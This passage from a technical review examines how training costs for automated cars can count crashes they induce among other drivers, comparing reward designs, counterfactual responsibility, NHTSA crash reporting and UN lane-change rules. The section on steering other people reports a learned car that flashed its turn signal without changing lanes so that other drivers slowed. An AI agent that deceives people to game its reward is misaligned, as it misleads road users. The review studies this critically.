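The result changes if the utility is speed, the example that Toghi and colleagues give. The cut-in saves the ego vehicle 18 m of travel. Suppose it stays in front of F for eight seconds while it passes the lorry, and G's driver reacts one second after F brakes. Nobody crashes, but F covers about 62 m less than it would have at 30 m/s, and G about 52 m less. Any angle above about 9° then makes the cut-in a net loss. A speed-based reward therefore protects F and G without predicting a crash, but it also discourages harmless lane changes that slow people down. It also counts a crash only as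 lost distance, much like a long traffic jam.

Valiente and colleagues count crashes as well as speed in the utility of each nearby vehicle, again with less weight for vehicles further away. They train their automated cars among three kinds of driver. The aggressive ones keep a time gap of only half a second plus one metre, or 16 m at 30 m/s, which is almost exactly G's gap. But they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they tailgate with perfect reactions, which still meets only half the conditions for the crash. A separate check replaces any action that would bring an automated car too close to a collision, and records the rejected action with a penalty so that the network learns from it.

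The effect of the angle also depends on how many vehicles are in view, because the reward in the actor-critic study adds up the rewards of all the other vehicles the car observes. At 45°, the car's own reward is one of 21 equally weighted rewards when 20 other vehicles are in view, and one of three when two are. The same policy would be far more self-sacrificing in heavy traffic than on an empty road, unless the designer averaged the others' rewards or gave distant vehicles less weight.

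### Charging for what the action changed

A cost can avoid the credit-assignment problem by using the same comparison as the definition of an induced crash, between the ego vehicle's action $a$ and a reference action $a_0$. If $n(a)$ and $n(a_0)$ are the numbers of vehicles that collide in the next few seconds in each case, the cost is

$$c_{\text{added}} = w\,\bigl[n(a) - n(a_0)\bigr]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign turns negative results into zero. For the cut-in, $n(a)$ is 2 and $n(a_0)$ is 0, so the ego vehicle pays for two collided vehicles. A crash elsewhere appears in both runs of the scene and cancels out, provided that the runs are short. Even a small change in one car's movement spreads through traffic and eventually reshuffles who crashes.

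Only scenes where something crashed in the first run need a second run, because otherwise the difference cannot be positive. At 0.07 crashes per scene, that is at most 7% of scenes, whereas running every scene twice would double the amount of simulation.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) predicts the difference with learned models instead of a second run. The setting is again a merge, where several automated cars learn together among human-driven ones. At each step, each automated car has its own cost, made up of a penalty for a collision and a penalty for a shrinking gap to the nearest car ahead or behind. The second penalty is the inverse of the time to collision.

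The method has four steps:

1. One model estimates how strongly each automated car influences each of the others.
2. For each action a car could take (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or hold speed), a second model generates eight possible futures for that car and for each of the other automated cars. The action's "tail risk" for a car is the average cost in the worst two of its eight futures.
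3. The car's responsibility is the amount by which the tail risk of its actual action exceeds the risk under a safer reference policy. The method ignores negative differences, weights the rest by influence and averages over the episode.
4. If a planned change to the policies would push the estimated costs too close to their limits, the method looks for a corrected change in which the cars with more responsibility have to reduce their risk more.

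The models are needed only in training. On the road, each car would decide from its own observations.

Teng and colleagues tested this on a simulated road 520 m long with a 100 m merging section. Half the vehicles started on the slip road. Light traffic had two or three automated cars and as many human-driven ones, and dense traffic had four or five of each. An episode succeeded if every car on the slip road merged and there were no crashes. The table compares CARGO with the best of seven other methods on each measure, over 300 test episodes per density.

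| Traffic | Success: CARGO | Success: best other | Episodes with a crash: CARGO | Episodes with a crash: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88.0% | 83.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 50.7% | 48.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Dense | 31.0% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

In light traffic, six episodes ended in a crash versus seven, a difference too small to be meaningful. In dense traffic, the counts were 14 versus 32, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But about 64% of CARGO's episodes in dense traffic ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge, so much of the remaining problem is cars that fail to complete the merge.

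### Whether CARGO counts F and G

CARGO assigns the ego vehicle no cost for the crash between F and G if both are human drivers, although the name of its central quantity, causal responsibility, suggests that it would. Only automated cars have costs, and the sum that defines responsibility includes only automated cars. With five cars of each kind on the road, 10 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two human drivers, and a crash in any of those pairs adds nothing to any car's cost. The published test crash rate does include these crashes, because it counts episodes with any collision.

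The penalty for the car behind does respond to F's approach. At the cut-in, F is 2.5 s from hitting the ego vehicle, so the penalty is 0.4 before weighting. It rises to 0.67 just as F starts to brake and returns to zero once F has slowed to 20 m/s. Like a penalty on the gap behind, it encourages the policy to leave F more room but does not account for G.

If F were automated, its collision with G would have a cost, and the ego vehicle could share the responsibility. Even then, the model may not predict far enough ahead. It predicts five steps, which is one second if the cars decide five times a second, as the description suggests. G hits F about three and a half seconds after the cut-in, and by the time the crash is within one second, the ego vehicle can do little about it. The cars' closing speeds would give some earlier warning, but the lane change itself would be assigned little of the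 responsibility.

Small samples can also miss rare mistakes. If one driver in twenty reacts as slowly as G's, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of eight generated futures contains such a driver. Otherwise, the estimated tail risk would be the same as with attentive drivers.

### When habit becomes the reference

A badly chosen reference can excuse the behaviour that the cost is meant to discourage. Teng and colleagues build their reference from the car's current policy $\pi$:

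$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\beta\rho(a)},$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the tail risk of action $a$ and $\beta$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the reference avoids risk. The reference takes risky actions less often than the car does, but it cannot stray far from what the car already does.

Suppose the ego vehicle can either cut in, with a tail risk of 2, or wait, with a risk of 0. The table shows its responsibility for a single cut-in, depending on how often it usually cuts in.

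| How often the current policy cuts in | How often the reference cuts in | Responsibility for one cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.97 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.76 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.14 |

A car that almost always cuts in bears less than a tenth of the responsibility of one that rarely does, for the same manoeuvre and the same risk. The limit on each car's own cost still applies and may restrict frequent cutting in. But a crash between human drivers such as F and G has zero cost, so that limit would not protect them.

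A fixed reference avoids this problem. Where the ego vehicle cannot keep its lane, RSS could supply the reference, which would be to give way until the gap is long enough. The cost would then count any harm beyond what giving way would have caused. The RSS distances would have to be short enough for busy traffic.

### Sharing the blame between drivers

The ego vehicle and G each broke the distance rules, and the crash would not have happened if either had complied. Charging the ego vehicle for what its action changed means charging it for the whole crash, but the same calculation also charges G for the whole crash. There are at least three ways to divide the blame:

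| Rule | Ego vehicle | G |
|---|---|---|
| Change one driver's action and leave the other's as it was | 1 | 1 |
| Change one driver's action and assume that the other complied | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each driver with the reduction in harm from correcting that driver's behaviour, averaged over all the orders in which the drivers could correct their behaviour one after another. The same rules apply to whole policies when several agents act in a shared Markov decision process. They then compare the expected cost under the agents' current policies with the expected cost if one agent, or a group of them, followed the reference policy.

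The first rule penalizes each driver for the whole crash. It is the right rule for training, though an insurer would reject it for counting the harm twice. The ego vehicle could have avoided the whole crash, and a policy penalized for less will accept too much risk. The Shapley value splits the penalty between the drivers, which doubles the highest acceptable chance of the crash from 5.6% to 11%. The second rule penalizes neither driver, so each policy could go on relying on the other to be careful.

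In a 2023 study, Cosner and others learned the shares of responsibility from driving data instead of setting them by a rule. For example, F closes in at 10 m/s with 25 m of room, so the two cars must together reduce their closing speed at 2 m/s² or more to avoid touching, ignoring reaction time. If the ego vehicle's share is 30%, it has to speed up at 0.6 m/s² while F brakes at 1.4 m/s². A training cost could penalize the ego vehicle for any shortfall. In the cut-in, the ego vehicle holds its speed, so its shortfall is the full 0.6 m/s².

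Learned shares describe what drivers do, which may not be what they should do. If the driver behind usually brakes when a car cuts in, that driver will get a large share and the car that cut in a small one. Shares between two cars also leave out any third car, so F and G would divide the effort of avoiding each other and the ego vehicle would get no share.

### Reliance on a model of other drivers

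A cost based on what would have happened needs a model of how people would have reacted. In an exact second run of the simulation, that model is the simulator's own traffic, so the cost is zero for any crash that the simulated drivers are alert enough to avoid.

Learned models add their own errors. Two cars may slow down together because one influenced the other, or because both saw congestion ahead. Teng and colleagues tested whether their method could distinguish these cases by simulating three vehicles in which A influenced B and B influenced C, while a hidden shared preference made all three behave alike. When each vehicle copied the one before it 20% of the time, the method found both real influences and hardly any false ones. At 10%, it still found the real ones in over 90% of cases, but it also falsely detected a direct influence of A on C in 68% of cases and of C on B in 57%.

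False links like these would penalize a car for harm it did not cause, as counting every crash does. This would happen less often than with a method that does not account for common causes, which often reported all four false links in the same test. Teng and colleagues warn that prediction errors accumulate over longer horizons, and that generating more futures reduces random variation but not bias in the model. The crash between F and G requires a longer horizon, where the predictions are less reliable.

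### Over-caution

Holding a car responsible for everything that happens around it may make it too cautious. CARGO provides the clearest measurement of this effect. Teng and colleagues retrained it so that all the automated cars bore equal responsibility, whatever each had done. In dense traffic, the average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the success rate from 31% to 13%. Safety did not improve either, as the share of episodes with a crash rose slightly, from 4.7% to 6.7%.

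A cost that counts every crash spreads blame much like the equal corrections in this experiment, though not identically. The result supports penalizing each car for its own contribution. Even with accurate attribution, the policy could still be over-cautious because it cannot tell which of the drivers behind is paying attention.

Toghi and colleagues consider a related complaint, that a car which slows down to let one driver in delays everyone behind it. They reply that both the automated and the human-driven cars travelled further on average with unselfish cars than with selfish ones, and that the slowdown dies out along the line because the gaps between cars can shrink and grow. But with selfish cars, most merges ended in a crash, and cars that crash or get stuck behind a crash cover less distance. The averages therefore mix the delay from making room with the delay from crashes. A fair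 answer would compare only episodes without a crash.

### Steering other people

An agent that benefits when others drive well has a reason to influence how they drive. Yan and colleagues found an example on a two-lane circular road with 44 vehicles, one of them automated. When they rewarded that car for everyone's speed, it stayed in its lane but kept flashing its turn signal. Cars in the other lane slowed down to let it in, which smoothed out the stop-and-go waves in that lane. A car rewarded only for its own speed also flashed its signal, but without this effect. The researchers attribute the tactic to a flaw in SUMO, though they note that a human driver might also slow down for a signalling car. On a real road the signal would mislead other drivers, who would presumably learn to ignore it.

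Toghi and colleagues design their automated cars partly to influence human drivers. In one of their illustrations, two automated cars position themselves to slow down one human driver so that another can cross to an exit. The slowed driver gets nothing in return and has not agreed to it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the length of the delay, the danger the other driver would otherwise face, and how the slowed driver reacts, since someone who feels boxed in may swerve or brake hard.

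Counting every crash could encourage more forceful intervention. A policy penalized for all crashes in the scene benefits from blocking a driver who is about to run a red light. Most people would welcome that if it worked, but the policy would have to judge other drivers' intentions and decide whom to block. The cost for added harm still discourages the ego vehicle from causing harm, but it does not create this incentive, because it gives no credit when the ego vehicle's action results in fewer crashes than the reference would.

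Teng and colleagues reward influence separately from responsibility. An automated car earns extra reward when its action makes another automated car more likely to do something that benefits the group, and loses reward when its action makes that less likely. Without this term, the success rate in dense traffic fell from 31% to 2.3%, and the share of episodes with a crash rose from 4.7% to 19.3%. Forbidding all influence would therefore hurt performance, at least among cars that have the same goals. Whether to influence human drivers this way is a separate question, since they are not part of the group whose reward the term serves.

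### Who chooses the weights

Counting harm to others in a cost requires weighing one person's interests against another's. Toghi and colleagues give human-driven and automated cars equal weight, reasoning that both carry people or goods. They also give crashes and failed merges equal weight when they choose the angle. That makes little difference in their simulator, where a failed merge is a crash, but elsewhere it would make a missed exit as bad as a collision. Their large bonus for a successful merge puts one driver's merge ahead of small delays to many others. Valiente and colleagues use one weight for the importance of each vehicle and another for the importance of its destination or manoeuvre.

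None of these weights follows from the data alone, and drivers who get held up on the motorway have no say in them. The best angle depends on the chosen measures and would probably change with a different bonus or mix of traffic.

An ego-only cost also contains such weights, but it sets them to zero for harm that does not involve the ego vehicle, and these zeros are easy to overlook because nobody has to write them down. Regulators could choose the weight of a crash between other drivers, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose for the RSS parameters, but compliance would be harder to check than with RSS. An inspector can measure the distance a car leaves when it cuts in, but an angle in a training reward shows only indirectly in how the car drives, and the same angle can produce different driving in different traffic.

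## What crash reports and traffic rules count

The crashes missing from an ego-only cost would matter less if someone counted them once the vehicle was on the road. In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's definition formally covers the crash between F and G, but the company may never learn that it happened.

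### Crashes without contact

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the reporting rules since June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The reporting company's vehicle is involved if it hits something, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact by steering, braking, accelerating or some other aspect of how it operates. The cut-in that makes F brake and G run into F fits that description, although nothing touches the ego vehicle.

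This reporting requirement is looser than the definition of an induced crash, which requires a second run of the scene with a different ego action. The company must report an allegation even if it has not yet checked whether it is true.

The company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a strike on a vulnerable road user. A tow-away also counts if the company's vehicle has an automated driving system, meaning one that does all of the driving at least some of the time. The harm can be to any vehicle or person in the crash. Less serious crashes of vehicles with such systems go into a monthly report. Neither the tow-away rule nor the monthly report applies to driver assistance that a person must supervise. If G hits F at 6 m/s and the only serious result is that F needs towing, the operator of a driverless ego vehicle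 must report the crash within five days, but the maker of a driver-assistance system in the same position need not report it.

The crosswalk crash, in which the ego vehicle hides a pedestrian from a second car that then hits them, also fits the definition. If the ego vehicle's stopping position contributed to the crash, or someone alleges that it did, the ego vehicle's operator must report the crash within five days.

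The company's duty to report starts when it receives "notice" of a crash, which can come from the vehicle, a news report, a customer or a lawsuit. But the ego vehicle drives on after the cut-in. F's driver may not connect that car with the crash or know whose it was, and the company's software may not flag a collision that happens behind the vehicle. The record can therefore miss crashes that an automated vehicle induced, and it can also include some that it did not induce.

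Outsiders may also struggle to see why a company reported a crash that involved no contact. The reason would normally be in the narrative, one of three fields in the report that companies can ask to keep confidential. If the agency agrees, a notice replaces the confidential passages in the public version.

*Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026) proposes a narrower definition of "crash". Marsh, who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, objects that the term includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. Some of the events are like that, but to exclude them an official would first have to decide what the manufacturer could have influenced, which is the point in dispute in a crash such as the one between F and G.

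The definition does require an impact. If G's driver had been alert and nobody had collided, F's emergency braking would not have appeared in the crash record. NHTSA reserves the right to consider incidents without a crash when it looks for safety defects, but the order does not require companies to report them.

### Cars that other drivers hit from behind

The order treats hitting and being hit differently when damage is minor. If the expected damage is $1,000 or less and the crash meets none of the five-day criteria, a company has to report it only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. If F bumps the back of the ego vehicle and does $800 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it, but it would if the ego vehicle did the same damage by bumping the lorry ahead.

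The rule has a similar effect to simulator fault rules that excuse a car when another hits it from behind. It leaves out minor rear-end strikes on automated cars but still counts minor strikes by them. A count of strikes from behind therefore misses many of the mildest cases, and it can be compared with a human baseline only if the baseline uses the same threshold. Police records are an uncertain source for such a baseline, because drivers often settle small bumps without calling the police.

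Crash reports are also harder to compare over time because NHTSA used to classify crashes by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system and now classifies them by which system was engaged before the crash. In some earlier reports, companies also confused automated driving with driver assistance, and the agency is working with them to correct those errors.

Even a complete count would not show why cars ran into the automated vehicle. The rate of such crashes is roughly a product:

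$$\text{strikes per km} = \text{hard stops per km} \times \text{share of hard stops in which the car behind fails to stop}.$$

Suppose one fleet makes 2,000 hard stops per million kilometres, and the car behind fails to stop in time in one of every 10,000 hard stops. Another fleet makes 1,000 hard stops over the same distance, and the car behind fails in one of every 5,000. Both fleets are struck 0.2 times per million kilometres. The first brakes hard twice as often, but the drivers behind it happen to be more alert.

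Telling them apart requires a record of the hard stops that ended without a crash, which crash reports don't include. Companies could compile one from their driving logs. The order requires only incident reports, not distance driven, so calculating even the rate on the left of the formula takes mileage data from another source.

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers on the same streets at the same hours would help, since the drivers behind should be about equally attentive in both groups. A higher rate for the automated vehicles would then suggest that the way they brake is a cause, but it would not be conclusive, because people may follow a car differently when they can see that nobody is driving it.

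Not every hard stop is a fault. If the narrative is confidential, the report can be the same whether the car stopped for a child or a shadow. In both cases the car may be stationary by the time another car hits it, so the report may make it look like a car waiting in a queue. An investigator would need to know what it stopped for and how closely it was being followed when it began to brake.

### Involvement and liability

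A liability insurance claim succeeds when the insured driver or company is legally responsible for someone else's loss, so a count of successful claims resembles an at-fault cost. The count would leave out most crashes in which another driver rear-ends an automated car, whether or not the automated car provoked them.

Suppose two fleets each drive ten million kilometres in similar traffic, and each has two successful liability claims against it. The first was involved in 20 crashes and the second in six, so the first had 18 crashes without a successful claim and the second had four. Comparing only liability claims would miss this difference, which could come from chance or from the streets they used, or could mean that the first fleet drives in ways that other road users don't expect.

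The table applies each measure to events from the three-car example, assuming that the ego vehicle is driverless and no one is seriously injured. The last column gives the likely outcome, because courts and insurers can divide responsibility.

| Event | Ego-only cost | Report to the agency | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F hits the ego vehicle, $3,000 damage | Full penalty | Yes | Mostly F |
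| F hits the ego vehicle, $800 damage | Full penalty | No | Mostly F |
| Ego vehicle hits the lorry, $800 damage | Full penalty | Yes | Ego vehicle |
| G hits F, $3,000 damage | 0 | Yes, if the company learns of an alleged contribution | Mostly G |
| F brakes hard and nobody collides | 0 | No | None |

In the fourth row, the ego vehicle's owner would face a claim only if someone identified the vehicle and showed that its cut-in was partly to blame. A low liability rate is therefore weaker evidence about induced crashes than about the vehicle's own collisions.

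### A limit on the braking a lane change may force

Crash reports and claims are filed after the harm, but traffic rules can apply to the lane change itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a numerical limit on how hard an automated car may make the driver behind brake. It governs systems that drive a car for long periods at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The figures below come from the version that entered into force in January 2023.

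The car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly when the lane change is not urgent. The regulation's example of a change that is not urgent is overtaking a slower vehicle, which is why the ego vehicle cuts in ahead of F. If traffic makes some braking necessary, and national rules are not more specific, three numbers apply:

- The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s².
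- Its braking is assumed to start 0.4 s after the lane-changing car's front wheel crosses the line, if the car was already moving sideways and had the other vehicle in view for at least a second beforehand. Otherwise, the figure is 1.4 s.
- The gap must never fall below the distance that the lane-changing car travels in 1.0 s.

If the ego vehicle holds its speed $v_E$ and F approaches faster by $\Delta v$, these conditions give a minimum distance at the moment the wheel crosses the line:

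$$d = v_E\,C + \Delta v\,B + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2A},$$

where $A$ is the braking limit, $B$ the delay and $C$ the time gap. The terms are the gap that must remain, the distance F gains before it brakes and the distance it gains while braking.

Separate numbers apply when the car has to change lanes to reach a safe stop, for instance because the driver has not responded to a request to take over. The car then only has to aim to respect the limit. The table gives the distances for the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and F at 30 m/s. The last two rows use the shortest delay, which is allowed only if the car has signalled for three seconds and approached the line gradually with F in view.

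| Lane change | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, F in view for a second | 3.0 m/s² | 0.4 s | 1.0 s | 40.7 m |
| Ordinary, otherwise | 3.0 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 50.7 m |
| To reach a safe stop | 3.7 m/s² | 0 s | 1.0 s | 33.5 m |
| To reach a safe stop, into a slower lane or the hard shoulder | 3.7 m/s² | 0 s | 0.5 s | 23.5 m |

The cut-in leaves a 25 m gap and moves the ego vehicle into a faster lane, so it falls short in each of the first three rows, and the fourth does not apply. F's driver reacts after a second and has to brake at 3.3 m/s² or more to avoid touching the ego vehicle. In the example, the driver brakes at 6 m/s².

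The 25 m cut-in would also be illegal at F's speed. When the vehicle behind is no faster than the one cutting in, the gap must be at least the distance the vehicle behind travels in 1.0 s, which is 30 m for F.

The regulation also requires a car that detects no vehicle in the target lane to assume that one is just beyond its rearward detection range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h, capped at 160 km/h. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an ego vehicle travelling at 72 km/h would need a rearward detection range of about 129 m to change lanes.

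These distances are far shorter than the 134 m that responsibility-sensitive safety required in the same example. That model accounts for the possibility that the ego vehicle brakes hard after it moves in. The UN formula uses the ego vehicle's current speed, though the assessment must include any slowing by the ego vehicle. Even so, human drivers often change lanes with less room than the regulation requires.

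### What the limit does for G

The limit's formula includes only the vehicle approaching the ego vehicle, not G, but the limit still gives G some protection. Suppose the ego vehicle moves in 40.7 m ahead of F, and F slows at 3 m/s². If G's driver reacts 1.8 s after F brakes, as in the original crash, G avoids F by braking at more than about 3.7 m/s², which is an ordinary firm stop.

As with the earlier cut-in at 35 m, the extra room helps G only if F's driver uses it. If the driver is startled and still brakes at 6 m/s², G hits F just as it did when the ego vehicle left only 25 m. The limit applies to the braking that the lane change makes necessary, and F's driver may brake much harder than that.

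Another provision protects G when F is the automated car. After a vehicle cuts in, the system must restore its following distance without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary. This is meant to limit string instability, in which each car in a line brakes harder than the one in front. The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent only if braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid it. In the example, a system that reacted within 0.35 s could avoid the ego vehicle by braking at about 2.3 m/s², so it would not need to brake as F's driver did.

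An automated car must also avoid cars that cut in closer than it is allowed to cut in itself. If it is closing at 10 m/s, it must avoid a car that moves in about 12 m ahead, provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for 0.72 s. When it changes lanes itself, it must leave more than three times that distance to a car closing from behind at the same speed.

The regulation also forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This ban could cover the crash between F and G, because it is not limited to collisions that involve the automated car. A narrower clause on lane changes covers only collisions with road users in the car's predicted path, so it would not apply to G. An inspector can measure compliance with the 3.0 m/s² limit on a test track, but to apply the general ban to that crash, someone would have to decide whether G's inattention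 was foreseeable.

A designer could also add the lane-change limit to the rule violations in an ego-only cost, which would penalize the 25 m cut-in without counting anyone else's crashes. To check the limit, the simulator needs only two speeds, a distance and how long F was in view. The cost would still be zero if F braked too hard after a lane change at 41 m and G hit F.

### The newer UN rules

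In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, which cover more than motorway-like roads. They are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Countries voted on the same requirements under two agreements. One, which does not include the United States, Canada or China, lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. The version under that agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

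The new rules are broader than Regulation 157 but less exact. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, quotes a requirement that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the standard as performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's. Such a driver would probably not cut in 25 m ahead of a car approaching 10 m/s faster, so the standard could rule out the manoeuvre. That would be a matter of judgement, because the standard has no equivalent of the 3.0 m/s² limit.

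The manufacturer must first make much of that judgement itself. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. The safety case may not cover crashes among other road users unless the manufacturer includes them or the authority asks for them. Monitoring has the same weakness as US crash reports if the company looks only at its own vehicle's contacts.

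One provision directly addresses the burden on others by forbidding unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance on how to interpret it, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn does not breach the rule, even though other drivers have to adapt their speed. This rules out a reading so strict that automated cars could never merge, but the proposal does not specify how much braking by F would be unreasonable.

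The United States voted for the rules under the second agreement, which does not make adopted rules binding in domestic law. NHTSA explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law, or to tell the forum why it cannot.
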